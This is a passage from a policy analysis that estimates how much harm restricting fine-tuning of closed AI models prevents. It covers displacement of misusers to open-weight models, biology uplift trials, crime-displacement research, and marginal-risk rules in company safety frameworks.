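Assuming that the loss of monitoring adds no harm favors the restrictions. Each percentage point added to the experts' chance of success adds two units of harm (10 × 0.01 × 20). If working without monitoring raised their chance from 50% to just over 64%, the restrictions would have no net benefit.

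The result also depends on how many of the 100 are experts. The next table changes that number and keeps everything else the same.

| Experts among 100 misusers | People stopped | Harm before | Harm after | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 21.9 | 10.5 | 52% |
| 5 | 86% | 69.5 | 50.5 | 27% |
| 10 | 81% | 129 | 100.45 | 22% |
| 20 | 72% | 248 | 200.4 | 19% |
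| 50 | 45% | 605 | 500.25 | 17% |

When there are no experts, the share of people stopped is a fair guide to the share of harm prevented, but a single expert makes it badly misleading. Adding experts beyond ten hardly changes the share of harm prevented, because ten experts already do nearly all the harm.

The amount of harm prevented rises with the number of experts, from 9.5 units to about 105, which the percentages don't show. Slightly hindering 50 experts prevents more harm than stopping 81 novices, so an evaluation should report both the amount and the percentage.

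### What happens when the open model catches up

Suppose these figures are for one month and open-weight models are six months behind closed ones. After six months, an open-weight model is as good as the closed one was at the start, so the chance of success returns to 60% for the experts and 10% for the nine novices who switch. Monthly harm rises to 120.9 units, and the restriction now prevents only 8.1 units, or 6%, because 81 novices still find switching too much trouble.

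Over two years, the restriction prevents:

6 × 28.55 + 18 × 8.1 ≈ 317 units

Without the restriction, there would have been 3,096 units over two years (24 months × 129 a month), so the restriction prevents about 10%. More than half of this effect comes in the first six months, and an evaluator who stopped measuring then would report a 22% reduction. If the open models caught up gradually instead of all at once, the two-year reduction would be closer to 8%.

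Open-weight models overtook GPT-4.1 in 2025, so restricting fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 in 2026 would start at the 6% stage. Restricting fine-tuning of each new leading model would start at 22% again with every release.

### Costs to lawful users

The formula deliberately leaves out the effect on lawful customers. An evaluator could convert their lost time into units of harm and subtract it, but the result would then depend on how many hours of a hospital's time equal one fraud. People disagree about that, and a single total would hide the disagreement. It is better to report both results, for example 28.55 units of harm prevented each month and 1,000 lawful jobs refused.

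The number of lawful jobs refused doesn't fully measure the burden on lawful customers either. A law firm might rebuild its drafting assistant on open weights in a week, while a clinic with no technical staff might lose its tool permanently. The evaluator needs to know how many lawful customers switched, how much time and money they spent switching, and how many gave up. A good open-weight substitute reduces both this burden and the restriction's benefit, so a restriction that achieves little may also burden few people.

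Hindering lawful users can add to the harm from misuse. Closed models' refusals probably slowed Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in. If an attacker used such a delay to steal more data, the evaluator should count that loss as harm from misuse and not count it again as a burden on lawful users.

### Trials with people

Researchers could measure most of the numbers in the worked example. To estimate the chances of success, they could randomly assign volunteers to use a fine-tuned closed model, an open-weight model that they can retrain, or the internet alone. The difference in success rates between the closed-model and open-model groups would show how much a refusal sets back someone who switches. Comparing the open-model group with the internet group would show how much the open model still helps that person. A fourth group that could only prompt the closed model would show how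 much fine-tuning adds.

The most useful precedent is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

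Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is too imprecise to show whether AI helped, because it is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

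Smaller steps gave clearer results. In the cell-culture task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on such tasks very unlikely, at least for novices using the models of the time.

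None of this measures displacement, because no group had an open-weight or fine-tuned model. The participants were also novices, who do little of the harm in the worked example. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests, so these novices already had some of what a misuser might hope to gain from fine-tuning. This suggests that in mid-2025, refusing to fine-tune a model would have taken little away from a novice in a laboratory, though newer models may well help novices more.

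A trial to measure displacement would have to be much bigger. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 10% and 5% success rates assumed for novices in the worked example, researchers would need at least 340 people in each group. Three groups would require more than 1,000 people, each spending up to 156 hours in the laboratory under Hong and colleagues' design. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ChatGPT o1 that was too small to give statistically significant results.

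### Choosing what to measure

Tests on a computer are cheaper, but they can produce very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. Hong and colleagues used many of the same models.

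The two results are compatible, because answering a question about cell culture is easier than keeping cells alive. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Success in the formula has to mean causing the harm, so the laboratory result is the better guide to the risk from weapons. A computer test would be a good guide to the risk of fraud, since fraudsters work on computers. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and researchers could in the same way compare how many people click on messages written by each kind of model.

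Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so a ban on fine-tuning would probably have kept little of that information from them.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. An evaluator who had put those numbers into the formula would have overestimated both success rates and the difference between them. It was still reasonable to expect a large effect. In reflections on the laboratory trial published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, one senior author recalls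 that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Researchers can also test the models without human participants. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned for harm with three open-weight models and a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The paper uses that version of o3 to represent the most a misuser could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. Training a closed and an open-weight model on the same rejected file would take far less time than a laboratory trial, but it wouldn't show what a novice could do with the models.

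### Before and after a restriction

Trials can't show how many people switch to open-weight models or give up, so researchers have to study real restrictions. One method is the interrupted time series, which is used in drug research. Giommoni and colleagues accepted such a study only if the intervention had a clear starting date, with at least three measurements before it and three after. OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 would qualify, with monthly fraud reports as the measurement. Researchers might track romance scams and use thefts of physical bank cards as the control, since a card thief has no use for a fine-tuned model.

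The effect of closing OpenAI's fine-tuning service would probably be too small to see in overall fraud figures. If people misusing the service were responsible for 1% of romance scams, and the closure cut their harm by 22%, romance scams would fall by about 0.2%, too little to distinguish from normal monthly variation. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 in June, so a change in fraud that summer could have come from a better open-weight model rather than the closure. A study that counted only scams that investigators had traced to a fine-tuned model would have a better chance of detecting the effect, but no such data is public.

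### Customers cut off on different dates

OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning in stages, so researchers could check whether each group of customers turns to open-weight models after it loses access. But the groups differed from the start. The organisations that lost access in May had never fine-tuned a model and probably had little need to, while the active customers who keep access until January may depend on it.

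A narrower comparison would avoid much of this problem. OpenAI cut off organisations on 2 July if they hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, which means since about 3 May. Imagine two companies that both ignored OpenAI's notice of 7 May and never used their models again. One had last used its model on 1 May and lost the right to train new ones. The other had last used its model on 5 May and kept that right. Those four days are probably a matter of luck, so if the first company later trains an open-weight model more often than companies like the second, losing access is the likely reason. (This works only if OpenAI applied the 60-day test once. If it kept applying the test, the second company lost access within days too.)

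Companies that ignore such a notice don't care much about fine-tuning, and nearly all of them are lawful. The comparison would therefore be better evidence of the burden on lawful users than of misuse. Only OpenAI has the dates of last use, so outsiders can't make the comparison without its help.

A provider could get better evidence by applying a new check, such as a request for identity documents, to a random half of its new customers. It could then compare the misuse it later finds in each half, and pay some of those who drop out to say what they did next. Fraudsters might lie or not reply, but lawful customers would have little reason to.

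### Displacement of ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied for decades whether preventing crime in one place moves it elsewhere, which they call displacement. They have often done so after someone made a particular place or target harder to attack, for example with better locks or street lighting. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures and found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. Where displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the fall in crime that the measure had achieved.

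In another 27% of the observations, crime fell in places or forms that nobody had targeted. Ron Clarke and David Weisburd called this "diffusion of benefits" in 1994, according to *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. The paper also reports that displacement is rarely total. One explanation for the diffusion is that burglars don't know exactly where the extra patrols stop, so they avoid the neighbouring streets too.

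Something similar could happen with AI. Someone turned away by one provider might assume that every company checks its customers, and give up on prompting models as well as fine-tuning them. The formula would then underestimate the benefit, unless the evaluator added the harm prevented outside the fine-tuning service. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

The crime research is a good reason not to assume that all misuse moves to open-weight models, but it probably understates how easily AI misuse can move. A burglar who gives up on one street has to find another worth the trip, while an open-weight model is equally easy to download from anywhere. Researchers who look for displaced crime only in the surrounding streets can also miss burglaries that moved across town. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* notes that few evaluations look for unintended effects.

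### Risk that other companies have already created

AI companies make a related judgement in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), such frameworks are especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This is also a judgement about marginal risk, and it depends on which tools count as existing.

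Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 published frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to the risk from competitors' models. The current rules of three companies differ in strictness:

- **Google.** Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the risk added by releasing a model as "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.
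- **OpenAI.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.
- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

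The worked example shows why it is a mistake to treat a low marginal risk as zero. Once the open-weight model has caught up, offering fine-tuning on the closed model adds 8.1 units of harm a month to the 120.9 that would happen anyway. The increase is small, but it comes from people who would not have used open weights instead.

According to Williams and colleagues, the added misuse would be zero only if misusers knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. They also note that switching from a closed model to an open one may be hard.

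Measuring one closed provider's restrictions alone can miss harm that several providers add together. Suppose two companies offer fine-tuning and anyone refused by one can easily go to the other. If only one company stops offering it, all 100 misusers move to the other and harm stays at 129. If both stop, harm falls to 100.45. Each company can truthfully say its own service adds no harm, although the two services together add 28.55. Google acknowledges that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues warn that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

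A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures how much a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later releases can't make the help look smaller. But this measures all the help the model gives, whereas the benefit of a fine-tuning restriction depends on what people could use instead today. A company needs the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a model is, and a comparison with current alternatives to judge whether a restriction is worth having.

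The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### What would have to become public

Most of the missing numbers sit in private records, or nobody has collected them.

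| What the formula needs | Who could supply it | What they would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| How many misusers there are | Closed providers | Refusals and bans counted by customer, with the share that human reviewers confirmed as harmful |
| Harm from those who stay | Closed providers | How many planted test jobs get through, and misuse found later in approved models |
| How many switch | Companies that host or train open-weight models | How many customers bring a training file that a closed provider has refused |
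| Chances of success | Providers and government testers | Results for closed and open models trained on the same files |
| Harm per success | Governments | Monthly victims and losses for each type of crime |
| Cost to lawful users | Closed providers | Wrongful refusals, delays and surveys of customers who left |

The number of misusers who switch to open-weight models is the hardest to find, but companies could measure part of it without showing each other their customers' data. A closed provider could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each training file that its reviewers confirmed as harmful. Companies that train open-weight models for customers could check new files against a list of these fingerprints and publish the number of matches. The fingerprints would have to match even after small edits, or a misuser could avoid detection by changing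 a few words. This method would also miss anyone who trains a model at home.

When police seize a fraudster's computer, they can check which AI models are on it and which online services its owner used. Publishing the totals would give researchers data that doesn't come from a closed provider's monitoring. The data would still be skewed towards criminals who get caught, but it could include people who had never used a closed model.

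Existing reporting rules won't fill these gaps. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but only on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's governance framework describes how the company reports serious incidents under Californian and European law. One example it gives of the risks it covers is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A fraudster who cheats 100 people a month would be far below that level, whichever model they used.
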